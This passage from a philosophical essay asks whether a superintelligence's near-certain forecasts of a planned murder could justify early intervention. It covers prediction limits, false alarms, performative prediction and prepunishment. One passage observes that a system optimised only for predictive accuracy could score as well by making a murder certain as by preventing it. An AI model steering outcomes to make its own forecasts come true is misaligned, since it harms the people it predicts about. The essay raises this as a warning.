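Aaronson himself says the idea is speculative, and he remains sceptical of it. He claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could refute it. It would fail, for example, if the brain turned out to have a clean "digital" layer that held everything relevant to thought, and quantum details affected that layer only as noise with known probabilities. It would also be uninteresting if a quantum event took a year to affect a decision, though he thinks a delay of ten seconds would be fine.

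Even if he is right, the limit may be less severe than it sounds. A predictor can forecast one of Doyle's acts without a copy of him, just as anyone can know that the General Motors chief will come to work dressed without a copy of the chief. But the predictor does need to know that no microscopic accident is likely to change the outcome. That may well be true if Doyle is firmly resolved. It is least likely to be true if he is still struggling with himself at the door, which is when Smilansky's "window of moral opportunity" is meant to protect him. If his choice is also undetermined in the sense that libertarians about free will mean, even a perfect copy might act differently.

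### The limit of the light cone

Ismael (2019) argues in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that determinism doesn't imply, as it seems to, that a predictor inside the world could work out what Doyle will do if it had enough information.

Even under determinism, only the total state of the world fixes the future. However long a list of past events seems to guarantee that Doyle will fire, one can always add another event that would prevent it, such as a meteorite heading for Pruitt's doorstep. Predicting with certainty that he will fire therefore also requires knowing that nothing is missing from the list, and collecting more facts cannot establish that.

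Relativity makes the point more exact. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event can affect the doorstep at 5.40 p.m. on day 30 only if light from it could get there in time. Physicists call the set of all such events the past light cone of the shooting. A predictor on day 29 can know only about events in its own past light cone, which is smaller. However short the interval between the forecast and the shooting, some events can affect the shooting but are too far away for the predictor to have heard of them. Ismael goes further and denies that these events have "already" happened in any objective sense, but the limit on prediction doesn't depend on that.

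The argument rules out absolute certainty at every horizon, but it gives little indication of how much doubt remains. Light can travel halfway round the Earth in less than a tenth of a second, so a predictor with sensors everywhere would be only very slightly out of date about anything on Earth. It could not see what was still on its way from space. For a forecast one day ahead, this includes anything now approaching at close to the speed of light from up to 26 billion kilometres away, several times the distance to Neptune. Most of that is starlight and stray particles, which would hardly ever matter to Doyle unless chaos magnified their effects. The difference between a 99.9999% forecast and a certain one would not matter in practice to an intervener.

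Ismael also discusses agents who defy any prediction they are told, but the light-cone argument applies even to a prediction that nobody reveals.

| Limit | A second ahead | A day ahead | A year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the person | Slight, because the act is already visible | Serious if the intention is private | Severe, because the motive may not exist yet |
| Unforeseen events | Almost none | Few | Many |
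| Chaos | Negligible | Unknown for brains | Probably serious |
| Brain states that nobody can copy | Probably slight, because their effects have mostly grown large enough to measure | Possibly serious, if such states exist | Possibly serious, if such states exist |
| Influences outside the predictor's light cone | Negligible | Negligible in most cases | Small, unless chaos magnifies them |

A prediction is therefore most likely to come close to certainty in the last day before the shot, especially in the last few seconds. Mediation, however, has to start by day 9, three weeks before the shot. A superintelligence might still predict very well that far ahead, and no known law of physics forbids it, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that it would.

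### False positives among eight billion people

A predictor that is extremely rarely wrong can still harm many innocent people if it watches everyone. Suppose each of the year's 450,000 homicides has one killer, and the system detects 99.9% of the killers beforehand. It finds 449,550 and misses 450. The share of its alarms that are correct depends on how often it flags someone who would not have killed.

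| False alarms per year | Innocent people flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One per million people | 8,000 | 98% |
| One per 100,000 | 80,000 | 85% |
| One per 10,000 | 800,000 | 36% |
| One per 1,000 | 8 million | 5% |

Even if a system wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, nineteen out of twenty of its alarms would be false, because innocent people outnumber killers by almost 18,000 to one.

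With the invented figures from Doyle's case, early action is worthwhile when more than 58% of alarms are correct, which requires a false-alarm rate below about four per 100,000. If the early measure is a public accusation, with *w* at 200, more than 84% of alarms must be correct, and a rate of one per 100,000 only just meets that threshold. Even the best system in the table would wrongly flag 8,000 people a year.

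The figures are also per year, and daily forecasts would give the system far more chances to be wrong. If it makes a new forecast about everyone each day and wrongly flags one person in a million each time, it could flag up to 2.9 million innocent people in a year. Only about 13% of its alarms would then be correct.

Looking only at people with a known grievance and a new gun would reduce the number of false alarms, because there are far fewer such people. But the innocent people in this group resemble killers more than other innocent people do, so the system would probably be wrong about a larger share of them.

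### Checking a forecast of one in a million

All this arithmetic assumes that someone knows the error rates. If a system gives Doyle a 98% chance of shooting, the number means little until someone has compared such forecasts with what happened. A system is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 98% chance happen about 98% of the time. But a system that gave every person on Earth the same chance of killing this year, about one in 18,000, would be calibrated and still wouldn't help anyone decide whom to stop. An intervener needs forecasts that are both calibrated and close to 0 or 1.

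A weather forecaster finds out every evening whether it rained, but checking predictions of rare events takes enormous samples. If a system's true false-alarm rate is one per million, there is a 5% chance that it will flag none of three million innocent people. Testers therefore need to run it on about three million innocent people without a single false alarm before they can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one per million. To show with the same confidence that the system detects at least 99.9% of killers, they need to test it on about 3,000 killers without a single miss.

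Good results on ordinary decisions don't show that a system is reliable near certainty. It might be perfectly calibrated when it assigns probabilities of 60% or 90% to purchases and button presses, and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred when it assigns a probability of one in a million. Those errors would come from strange cases that ordinary tests hardly contain, such as a novelist who buys a pistol and watches a stranger's house to get the details right.

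Checking the alarms themselves is worse, because someone has to leave the flagged people alone and see what they do. Fifty alarms would give a fair idea of whether a system is right 98% or 85% of the time, since it would make about one mistake at 98% and seven or eight at 85%. But if the system is right 98% of the time, about 49 people would die in the test.

Testers could instead use past cases and hide the outcomes from the system, as Salganik and colleagues did with half of their families. This is probably the best available method, though old records won't contain everything a superintelligence could observe now, and people's behaviour may have changed since.

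Once the system starts to act early on its forecasts, a murder still reveals a killer it failed to flag, but false alarms become hard to detect. If it talks to a flagged man on day 8 and he goes home on day 30 without killing anyone, the outcome doesn't show whether the talk stopped him or he was never going to kill.

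## Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a superintelligence predicts on day 8 that Doyle will shoot Pruitt, and because of that prediction it talks to Doyle and persuades him not to. The prediction is then wrong, because the talk it prompted worked.

A prediction is reflexive if making it, sharing it or acting on it changes the chance of the predicted event. Such a prediction can be self-defeating, like this one, or self-fulfilling. A superintelligence would face this problem when it acted on a forecast about Doyle, and more severely if it told him the forecast.

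### Forecasts with an "if" in them

"Doyle will shoot Pruitt" is a plain forecast. "Doyle will shoot Pruitt if nobody intervenes" is a conditional forecast, and it can still be true after somebody intervenes, just as "the milk will boil over if nobody turns down the heat" is still true after the cook turns it down.

Kaiserman discusses an argument that anyone who is seriously considering whether to prevent a crime cannot know that it will happen. Suppose Ben, the officer who wants to punish Algy today for tomorrow's speeding, can do so by locking him up for a night. Then he can presumably keep him a day longer and prevent the offence. As long as Ben might do that, he doesn't know that Algy will speed, because it depends on a decision Ben has not made yet.

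Kaiserman accepts this but replies that Ben can give up the option. If Algy is determined to speed whenever he is free, only life imprisonment or constant surveillance would stop him, and both are out of proportion to the offence. Once Ben has decided against them, he can know that Algy will speed.

That reply works for prepunishment, which needs the offence to happen, but it doesn't help someone who wants to save Pruitt. While a benevolent superintelligence is deciding whether to prevent the murder, it cannot know that the murder will happen. It only needs to forecast what Doyle will do if it leaves him alone and what he will do if it talks to him. Kaiserman thinks such conditional knowledge is ordinary. For example, he knows that his friend will cycle to work tomorrow whether or not he himself watches the football.

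Confusing the two kinds of forecast can be dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Doyle shoots if everyone leaves him alone, but a 90% chance if two officers visit him on day 12, because he will assume that Pruitt sent them. If the predictor's inputs include the planned visit, it will correctly put the chance of a shooting at 90%. A police chief who treats that figure as a reason for the visit is making a mistake, because the visit causes most of the risk.

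Kaiserman describes a similar case. An oracle tells Jim that Rosie will assault him, but not why. Jim jails her for it in advance, and she is so angry that she assaults him when she gets out. The forecast was right, but Jim caused the assault by acting on it. In another version, Rosie hates Jim so much that she would have attacked him anyway, and jail only gives her a different motive. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the first kind of prophecy "transformative", because it changes the outcome to match the prediction, and the second "operative", because it changes only how the outcome comes about. Jim can't tell from the assault alone which kind he received.

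A superintelligence that could forecast Doyle's response to every approach would not send the two officers. It might ask his sister to ring him instead. The risk is that a system could be good at predicting what people do when left alone but bad at predicting how they respond to interference. The two skills depend on different data, and nobody yet has records of how angry men respond to a call from a superintelligence.

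### Prevented harms leave no record

False alarms are hard to spot once a system acts on them, which is a case of the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that the data for judging a way of making decisions come from the same decisions that people want to improve. For example, a court can see which released defendants went on to offend, but not which detained defendants would have.

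If the system talks to a hundred flagged men and none of them kills anyone, the number who would have killed without that conversation could be anything from zero to a hundred. A thousand more cases of the same kind would not narrow it down.

Retraining a system on such a record could be worse than not retraining it. The system would learn to predict that men with a grievance, a new pistol and their enemy's address hardly ever kill anybody. It would stop flagging them, and some of them would then kill.

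*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests partly remedying a related problem in hospitals by giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. The same approach would stop the system from learning the false lesson about men with pistols. But if the system intervenes with every man it flags, ignoring the outcomes it influenced leaves it no flagged men to learn from.

### Accuracy as a goal

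Computer scientists have studied such feedback since 2020 under the name "performative prediction", which Perdomo and three colleagues introduced. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of forecasting the fastest driving route. If enough drivers take that route, they cause a traffic jam and it is no longer the fastest. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as an intervention that directly affects the person it concerns, and mentions the property website Zillow, whose price estimates influence what houses sell for.

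In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution *D*, whatever predictor is in use. In performative prediction they come from *D*(*f*), which depends on the predictor *f*. If *L*(*h*, *D*) is the average error of a predictor *h* on data from *D*, there are two ways for *f* to be the best:

- *f* is stable if *L*(*f*, *D*(*f*)) ≤ *L*(*h*, *D*(*f*)) for every alternative *h*.
- *f* is optimal if *L*(*f*, *D*(*f*)) ≤ *L*(*h*, *D*(*h*)) for every alternative *h*.

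A predictor is stable if it is more accurate than any alternative in the world that its own use has produced. It is optimal if it is still the most accurate when each alternative is tested in the world that using that alternative would produce.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasts can be right on average and still be uninformative. In its example, an event becomes one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if the forecast is higher. A forecaster who switches between 50% and just above 50% is right on average, and no rival would do noticeably better on the resulting data. But these forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss, with an average squared error of about 0.25. A forecaster who always announces 0%, or always announces 100%, has an error of only 0.01,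 because the outcome then matches the forecast 99% of the time.

This is a warning against building a superintelligence whose goal is to predict people accurately. In Perdomo's example, announcing 100% scores exactly as well as announcing 0%. If the event were a murder, a system built only for accuracy would score as well by making it nearly certain as by making it nearly impossible. Perdomo notes that designers can instead choose a measure of loss that rewards a particular outcome. A benevolent system would have a goal of that kind, since it would aim to keep Pruitt alive even if that made its prediction about Doyle wrong.

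### Accurate models that harm patients

Doctors often use statistical forecasts to choose treatments, and the forecasts can keep looking accurate while decisions based on them harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects, and decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and doctors stop treating patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre is now withholding the treatment from the patients it would help.

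A routine check would not reveal the mistake. A common measure of such models is the AUC, which here is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of these survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The AUC rises from 0.60 when the centre treats everyone to 0.71 after it stops treating the fast-growing tumours. It rises because one in five of the patients with fast-growing tumours now dies within six months but would have survived that long with radiotherapy.

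*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a mistake can persist. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO, which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receive it. A superintelligence that always had men like Doyle arrested would likewise never find out that a phone call had become enough.

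In Doyle's case, unlike the cancer centre's, the intervention goes to the people with the worst forecasts, none of whom received it before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that a falling AUC here means the intervention is helping, and a rising AUC means it is doing harm. If talks work, high-risk men become more like everyone else and harder to tell apart from them. If visits provoke the men, they become easier to tell apart. The result assumes that the model divides people into only two groups and that everyone received the same treatment before, so it shows what can happen but is not a test police could apply.

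They also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for choosing treatments. Suppose men with a 98% forecast kill 98% of the time when nobody intervenes. If they still do so after the system begins to intervene, the interventions have no effect. A useful system's forecasts will look badly wrong, and someone who judged it by its accuracy might switch it off. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call such a model "beneficial self-defeating" in a 2023 preprint of the same paper.

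### Checks that remain

A judge could first test the superintelligence on acts that nobody needs to prevent. On day 8, the system could put twenty forecasts about Doyle's next day in a sealed envelope, such as whether he will ring his brother or skip lunch. If a shrewd friend would get each one right 70% of the time, and the questions are independent, the friend has less than one chance in a thousand of getting all twenty right. The test takes a day, which would leave just enough time for mediation.

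However, success at predicting people's lunches is weak evidence that a system can predict murders. Better tests would involve rare, momentous acts that don't harm others, such as walking out of a job or reconciling with an estranged father. These acts still differ from murder, but if a system could predict them weeks ahead for thousands of strangers, we would have some reason to trust its predictions of murder.

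A judge can also look for cases where nobody intervened with a flagged man, perhaps because an officer was ill or did not believe the forecast. These cases are useful but may be rare, and an officer who ignores a forecast may have noticed something reassuring about the man.

In the preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial as the best check, in which only some doctors have access to the model. For murder, leaving the comparison group alone would be unacceptable, but officers could act late instead, watching the men in that group and seizing any who turned up at the intended victim's door.

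If a system flags fifty men and is right about 98% of them, about 49 deaths would be expected without intervention. Late action that fails 2% of the time would reduce that to about one. Even one death would be a terrible thing to accept for a test, but the trial would provide much of the evidence that is lost when officers act early. When officers seize an armed man at the door, the only remaining doubt is whether he would have turned back at the last moment.

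Late interception therefore produces much better evidence than early action, and a system that always acted early would gradually lose the ability to tell whether its forecasts were still right. A superintelligence with excellent forecasts would have some reason to act late in a few cases just to keep checking them. The men in those cases would bear a heavier burden than necessary, and their intended victims would face a greater risk, for the benefit of people the system flags later.

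### The paradox of predictability

The envelopes in the first test have to stay sealed, because Doyle might read the prediction and skip lunch to prove the system wrong. In Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report* (1956), a police agency called Precrime arrests people for murders that three seers have foreseen. Its chief, Anderton, learns that he is going to kill a man he has never heard of. The seers' reports differ because each builds on the one before. In the first, he commits the murder. In the second, he has read the first and decides not to. In the third, he knows about the second and commits the murder after all.

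Rummens and Cuypers (2009) reduce the problem to a short derivation in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. At 5 p.m., a predictor has to write down what Doyle will do at 5.40. Let *A* be Doyle's act and *P* the prediction, where 1 means shooting and 0 means going home.

1. The prediction is correct only if *P* = *A*.
2. Doyle reads the prediction before he acts.
3. Doyle is contrary, and does the opposite of whatever he reads, so *A* = not-*P*.
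4. The predictor therefore needs a *P* for which *P* = not-*P*, and there is none.

The argument doesn't depend on free will. Ismael gives the example of a box that flashes red when fed the prediction "green", and green when fed "red". The box is deterministic, and any electrician could build one. Knowing exactly how it works doesn't help the predictor feed it a correct prediction.

A silent onlooker doesn't have this problem, because if he knows that the predictor will write 0, he can work out that Doyle will shoot. Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference by counting equations. In a deterministic world, the initial state *U* fixes both the prediction and the act, so *P* = *g*(*U*) and *A* = *h*(*U*). An observer outside that world makes a separate prediction *P*\* and only has to set *P*\* = *A*, which gives three equations for three unknowns. For the predictor inside the world, the third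 equation is *P* = *A*, which adds a condition on two quantities that *U* has already fixed. The two may agree, but they don't have to. An onlooker in the next room is inside the world, but he is in nearly as good a position as the outside observer if he has no influence on Doyle.

Michael Scriven published a version of the paradox in 1965 in which nobody tells the person the prediction. The person has the predictor's information and computing power, works out the prediction and does the opposite. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers think this goes too far, since an outside observer could still predict what the person does.

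David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven in 1966. Rummens and Cuypers count them among those who thought the paradox depended on how fast the two sides could calculate. Suppose the predictor considers writing 1, realises that Doyle would then go home, considers 0 instead, realises that Doyle would then shoot, and so on. If Doyle can follow this reasoning, and each step takes time, whoever calculates faster determines whether the prediction is correct.

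That would seem to favour a superintelligence, but it could be sure of a correct forecast only by delivering it too late for Doyle to react. People take roughly a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal, and longer to understand a sentence. A fast enough system could wait until Doyle could no longer do anything else, then show him a correct forecast a tenth of a second before he fired. Rummens and Cuypers think this hardly counts as prediction. If the system must tell him at 5 p.m., he has forty minutes to do the opposite, however much computing power the system has. If both sides could calculate infinitely fast, the answer would switch endlessly between 0 and 1.

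### Announcing a probability

Few people defy predictions as consistently as Ismael's box, and a forecast doesn't have to be a yes or a no. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon answered this worry for election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered it for social events in general. Perdomo recounts that they used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct.

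To illustrate the idea with a single probability, let *R*(*q*) be the probability that Doyle shoots after hearing that the probability is *q*. The announcement is correct if *R*(*q*) = *q*. *R*(*q*) is at least *q* when *q* = 0 and at most *q* when *q* = 1. So if *R* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the announcement never causes a jump in the response, *R*(*q*) must equal *q* for some *q* from 0 to 1.

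Suppose Doyle has a 90% chance of shooting if he hears no forecast, and each percentage point in the announced forecast lowers that chance by 0.6 points because the forecast shocks him. Then *R*(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.6*q*, and the only correct announcement is *q* = 0.9/1.6, or about 56%.

| What Doyle hears | Probability that he shoots |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| "30%" | 72% |
| "56%" | 56% |
| "90%" | 36% |
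| "100%" | 30% |

The system's 90% forecast is therefore correct only if the system keeps it private. If the system announces a forecast, the correct one is 56%. A false forecast would protect Pruitt better, because telling Doyle that he is certain to shoot would reduce the risk to 30%.

If the response to a prediction jumps, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose Doyle ignores any figure up to 50% and shoots with a probability of 90%, but any higher figure frightens him enough to lower the probability to 10%. Any announcement up to 50% is too low, and any above 50% is too high. Such jumps are common where people act on thresholds. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed level.

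Perdomo proves that a forecaster can get round this by choosing the announcement at random. If the system tells slightly more than half of a large group of men like this "50%" and the rest "51%", the average forecast and the share who shoot both come to about 50.5%. But the forecast for each man is wrong by about forty points, so being right on average would be little help to someone intervening at Pruitt's door. The method also has to learn from many cases, and Doyle will make this choice only once.

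Some people have the opposite problem, because they believe what they hear about themselves. Suppose a suggestible man has a 10% chance of shooting after hearing any figure below 50%, and a 90% chance after hearing any higher figure. Announcing 10% or 90% would be correct, so accuracy gives the system no reason to prefer either. Ismael makes a similar point about an oracle answering a question about its own next answer, which can answer as it likes because it cannot be wrong. A superintelligence choosing between the two figures is deciding whether the man will probably become a murderer, and should not pretend to be only forecasting.

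### Warnings

A self-defeating prediction is useful to someone who wants to prevent a harm. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, and God spares the city. Jonah's forecast proves false because the people heed it as a warning. Doyle is the predicted culprit rather than the victim, but a warning could change his behavior too.

A warning also avoids the choice between honesty and safety in the table, because the system can give Doyle the conditional forecast: "If I had said nothing, there would have been a 90% chance that you would shoot Pruitt." This remains true whatever he does next. If he reacts to it as he would to a plain "90%", the risk drops to 36% without the system lying to him. However, he may not believe the forecast, and he cannot check it.

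Warnings are gentle and need little lead time, whereas on day 20 it is too late for mediation. In the cost model, waiting to seize Doyle at the door has an expected loss of 36 when *p* is 0.9. Suppose the system warns him first, and the warning has the same burden of 2 as an early talk and the same wrong of 50 if he would have refrained anyway. The expected loss falls to 21.4, made up of 2 + 5 for the warning and 0.36 × 40 = 14.4 for the chance that an arrest is still necessary. The warning also leaves the decision with Doyle, which matters to anyone who thinks that taking it away would wrong him.

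People respond to warnings differently, though. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people often accept or reject a prediction for a reason. Someone may defy it because he learns that the predictor wants to manipulate him, or because it shows him that his urges come from a source he doesn't respect. They call this ability "take-it-or-leave-it control", and think people could have it even in a deterministic world. A warning relies on this control. It works best on someone who is ashamed of what he was about to do, and may not deter someone who is proud of it. Worse, a warning might prompt Doyle to go to Pruitt's house that same evening, before anyone can stop him.

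### Secrecy and its costs

Once Doyle has heard the warning, the system's estimate of the chance that he will shoot falls from 90% to 36%, which is below the 58% break-even point for further early action. The estimate can stay at 90% only if the forecast is kept secret.

A better system might predict exactly how Doyle would react to each possible message. For instance, it might predict that he will go home if his sister tells him about the first forecast. It could then still predict with certainty what he would do after the warning, but only as long as he didn't learn of this second forecast too. If he did, the system would need a third forecast of his reaction to the second. The system can tell Doyle a great deal, but if he is contrary, it must always withhold its latest forecast from him.

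To keep its forecasts secret, the system would also have to hide its policy of warning people, because someone who knows the policy can learn from not being warned. Kaiserman imagines that the police write to everyone they know will commit a crime and escape punishment. Suppose a man on the verge of murder thinks there is an even chance that the police can foresee his crime and, independently, an even chance that they can punish it. Receiving no letter raises his estimate of the chance of punishment from one half to two thirds. Similarly, if everyone knows that the superintelligence rings people who are about to kill, Doyle can learn something from not getting a call.

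There are legitimate reasons to keep a prediction secret from the person it concerns. If Doyle would respond to a warning by attacking sooner, telling him endangers Pruitt. And a man who was never going to hurt anyone is better off not hearing that a machine predicted he would commit murder, provided nothing else happens to him as a result.

But if something does happen to him, secrecy takes away his chance to object. The novelist who buys a pistol and watches a stranger's house could clear up the mistake in a minute if somebody asked her. If she doesn't know about the forecast, she can't correct it, and the system loses information that only she could give. A guilty man like Doyle loses the chance to change his own mind. He might have been horrified by the forecast and given up his plan, and an intervener who steers him away without his knowledge never finds out whether he would have. If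 he later discovers that somebody was secretly managing his life, he has the sort of reason Rummens and Cuypers describe for defying the next prediction.

These drawbacks seem serious enough that the system should normally tell Doyle, at least when a warning is likely to lower the risk and officers can still stop him if it fails. Telling him mainly makes the prediction less certain, and that certainty was useful only for protecting Pruitt with as little harm to Doyle as possible. Secrecy is easier to defend when a warning would make Doyle act sooner. Even then, once Pruitt is safe, somebody should tell Doyle what the system predicted and what it did in response.

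## Whether certainty alone permits early action

So far, the main doubts about acting early against Doyle have been that the forecast may be wrong and is hard to check. Suppose neither problem arises. On day 8 the superintelligence, the judge and the police all know that Doyle will shoot Pruitt unless the superintelligence does something. They still have to decide what they may do to a man who has only made up his mind.

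Philosophers have mostly argued about whether anyone may punish a person before he commits a predicted harm, which is harsher than stopping him. Some of their arguments also apply to stopping him, but the most ingenious one does not.

### Punishing Algy before he speeds

Christopher New defended prepunishment in 1992 with the case of Algy, the driver Ben can't fine after he speeds. Algy offers to be punished in advance. Kaiserman drops the offer in his version, Speedster, because criminals don't usually volunteer for punishment. He also replaces the fine with a night in jail, so that Algy doesn't seem to be buying permission to speed. Ben arrests Algy against his will and releases him the next morning, and Algy then speeds as predicted.

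New thinks that Ben acts fairly. If punishment repays a wrong, that alone doesn't determine when the repayment must happen. *The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012) explains that New's article, *Time and Punishment*, combines this moral claim with the claim that only our ignorance of future crimes keeps us from punishing them early. New concedes that people may never know enough to do so, but he sees no deeper moral objection.

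Kaiserman challenges the common assumption that what someone deserves depends on what he has already done, using Fred Feldman's example of a soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission and seems to deserve honours before he leaves. He might deserve them for volunteering, but if he backs out at the last minute, many people would feel that he never deserved them. This suggests that he would deserve them for the mission itself. Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, finds this argument too controversial to support New's case, and it does depend heavily on how one judges a single example.

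In his 1994 reply, Smilansky granted that Ben may know Algy will speed, but insisted that Algy still has a "window of moral opportunity". New answered in 1995 that leaving that window open would be an empty gesture. He added that Ben is recognising how Algy will use his power to choose, not ignoring that power, just as a commander might decorate kamikaze pilots before they take off.

*The Ethics of Pre-Punishment* points out that people often demand stronger grounds for harming someone than for rewarding him. Certainty removes the need for this stricter standard if its only purpose is to guard against mistakes. But if the standard reflects something we owe to people, we can infer little about Algy's night in jail from the pilots' medals.

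Kaiserman supports New with a stranger example. Suppose Algy has a time machine that he will never use. In a sense, he could still go back, burn his car and undo last year's speeding. Nobody would say that Ben must therefore leave it unpunished. So being able to prevent a crime doesn't by itself protect someone from punishment, and Smilansky has to explain why it should when the crime is still in the future. The challenge is fair, although few people have firm intuitions about duties in cases involving time travel.

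But an example from the same article counts against New's view. Kaiserman says he knows that Chris will vote Liberal Democrat next week, because Chris told him so. That knowledge doesn't entitle Kaiserman to fill in Chris's ballot paper. Chris has the right to cast his own vote however predictable it is, so finding out what someone will do is not the only reason to leave a choice with him.

This helps Smilansky less than it seems to, because Chris is entitled to vote as he likes, whereas Doyle is not entitled to shoot Pruitt. Blocking the shot takes away nothing Doyle has a right to. On day 8, though, Doyle is entitled to drive his car, keep his thoughts to himself and walk about freely. The window of moral opportunity is therefore a weak objection to stopping the murder, but a stronger one to stopping it by taking those freedoms away.

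### Duties that never arise

Kaiserman bases his own argument for prepunishment on duties, to answer the worry that punishing one person to deter others merely uses him. Victor Tadros, a philosopher of criminal law, holds that we may sometimes use a person in this way if he has a duty to bear the cost. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a man into its path. If he would only be bruised, he arguably has a duty to accept that, and pushing him does not wrong him. A broken leg would be too much to demand. But if he maliciously injured one of the five yesterday, he owes that victim more, and perhaps even a broken leg is not too much. On this view, wrongdoers acquire further duties because of what they did, and punishment enforces those duties.

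An obvious objection is that Algy has no such duty yet. Kaiserman agrees that Algy's only duty today is not to speed, even if everyone knows he will speed, but thinks other people may already treat Algy according to the duty he will have.

Kaiserman gives the example of a man who broke one of Sally's arms yesterday and will break both of Terry's tomorrow. Sally and Terry each face a separate attack now. A bystander, Barry, can stop one by pushing the man into the attacker's path, which will give the man a black eye. Kaiserman thinks Barry should save Terry, because the man will have wronged Terry more. He finds the same reasoning in contract law. In many places, a buyer who learns that a seller will not deliver can sue before the delivery date.

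The contract example is weak because, as Kaiserman notes, some judges regard the seller's announcement as a breach in itself. If they are right, the buyer is suing over something the seller has already done. The case of Sally and Terry is better, but it depends on the man really breaking Terry's arms, so the argument can't be used for prevention. If the superintelligence asks Doyle's sister to ring him and he stays at home, he will never shoot anyone or acquire the duties of a man who has, so there is no future duty to enforce early.

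Justifying early punishment by desert runs into the same problem. Milevski distinguishes weak prepunishment, after which the person can still commit the crime, from strong prepunishment, which detains him long enough to prevent it. Under the strong form, he never commits the crime that was supposed to make him deserve the punishment. Milevski still thinks it is pointless to wait for a crime we know is coming, and defends acting early on the utilitarian ground that it prevents harm.

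New's argument about pointless waiting therefore also applies to prevention, but the arguments from desert and future duties do not. Prevention is justified instead by Pruitt's claim not to be shot, which others may help him enforce.

The change also affects what an intervener may do. A judge can consider how much punishment Doyle deserves, and may punish him after the danger has passed. Someone defending Pruitt has to stop when the danger ends, and has no reason to make Doyle suffer or to condemn him.

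### Future conduct, present intention and past acts

Defending Pruitt is not enough by itself to justify whatever an officer does to Doyle. Nobody may kill a passer-by to save Pruitt, but an officer may kill Doyle while Doyle is raising his arm. Philosophers say Doyle is then liable to the force, meaning that it does not wrong him, but they disagree about what makes him liable.

On one view, it is enough that Doyle is going to do the harm. The philosopher Gregg Caruso rejects the idea of deserved punishment and compares dangerous people to carriers of an infectious disease. *Criminal Justice As Social Justice*, a review of his work, explains that he thinks the right of self-defence permits us to separate people who pose a threat from everyone else. A carrier has usually done nothing wrong, so guilt is not required. But quarantine ends with the infection and is supposed to be no harsher than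 necessary, so the comparison supports moving Doyle out of Pruitt's way much better than it supports hurting him.

If future conduct were enough to justify serious force, Doyle would have been liable to it as a baby. If the truth about day 30 made him dangerous, he was already dangerous before day 8. In practice nobody needs to use force on a baby, because decades remain in which to do something gentler, but surely that explains only part of our reaction. Most people would also think that the baby had done nothing to lose his protection.

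Doyle's intention on day 8 is a better ground for force than his future, because it is his own and he is to blame for it, but it is still a poor one. One ordinary reason for ignoring mere intentions is that people often abandon them, and certainty about day 30 removes that reason. Another is that even when we are certain what a person will do, he should be able to have a terrible thought, or even a terrible plan, without anyone seizing him for it while he has done nothing.

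A third possibility is that he must have done something. American law mostly works this way. The legal scholar Stephen Morse calls the traditional system "desert/disease jurisprudence", under which the state may lock up people who deserve it for a crime, or people whose mental disorder makes them dangerous and not responsible. Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* describes a similar principle in Michael Corrado's work, that however dangerous responsible people are, the state may use force against them to prevent crime only by punishing or threatening to punish them.

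Doyle is sane and has committed no crime, so on day 8 he falls into the gap. Oddly, this leaves Pruitt with less protection from a sane enemy than from a deluded one. In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, Ferzan (2011) wants to fill the gap without calling the intervention punishment. She argues that a responsible person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, which she calls "liability to preventive interference". She observes that states currently fill the gap by criminalizing early preparations, although these deserve little or no punishment.

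Alec Walen, another legal scholar, holds that liberal principles sometimes allow the preventive detention of responsible people. He treats the presumption that someone will obey the law as a status that a person can lose, for instance by committing a serious crime. A superintelligence's perfect forecast would replace the presumption if it were only a guess about how people behave. But if it is a status, Doyle keeps it until he does something to forfeit it, even if everyone knows he will.

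A rule that requires conduct before anyone may use force is worth having even with a perfect forecaster, because it gives people control over whether others may use force on them. If Doyle becomes liable by setting out to kill Pruitt, he can avoid liability by not setting out. But if a fact about day 30 makes him liable, he may be liable before he has formed the intention, when he has had no occasion to choose anything.

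### Khidr, the rebellious son and Ishmael

Religious writers considered forecasts that were certain to be right long before anyone imagined a machine making them. In chapter 18 of the Qur'an, Moses travels with a servant of God, whom tradition calls Khidr. Khidr kills a boy they meet, and Moses protests that the boy has killed nobody. Khidr later explains that the boy would have burdened his believing parents with rebellion and unbelief, that God would give them a better child, and that he had not acted on his own authority.

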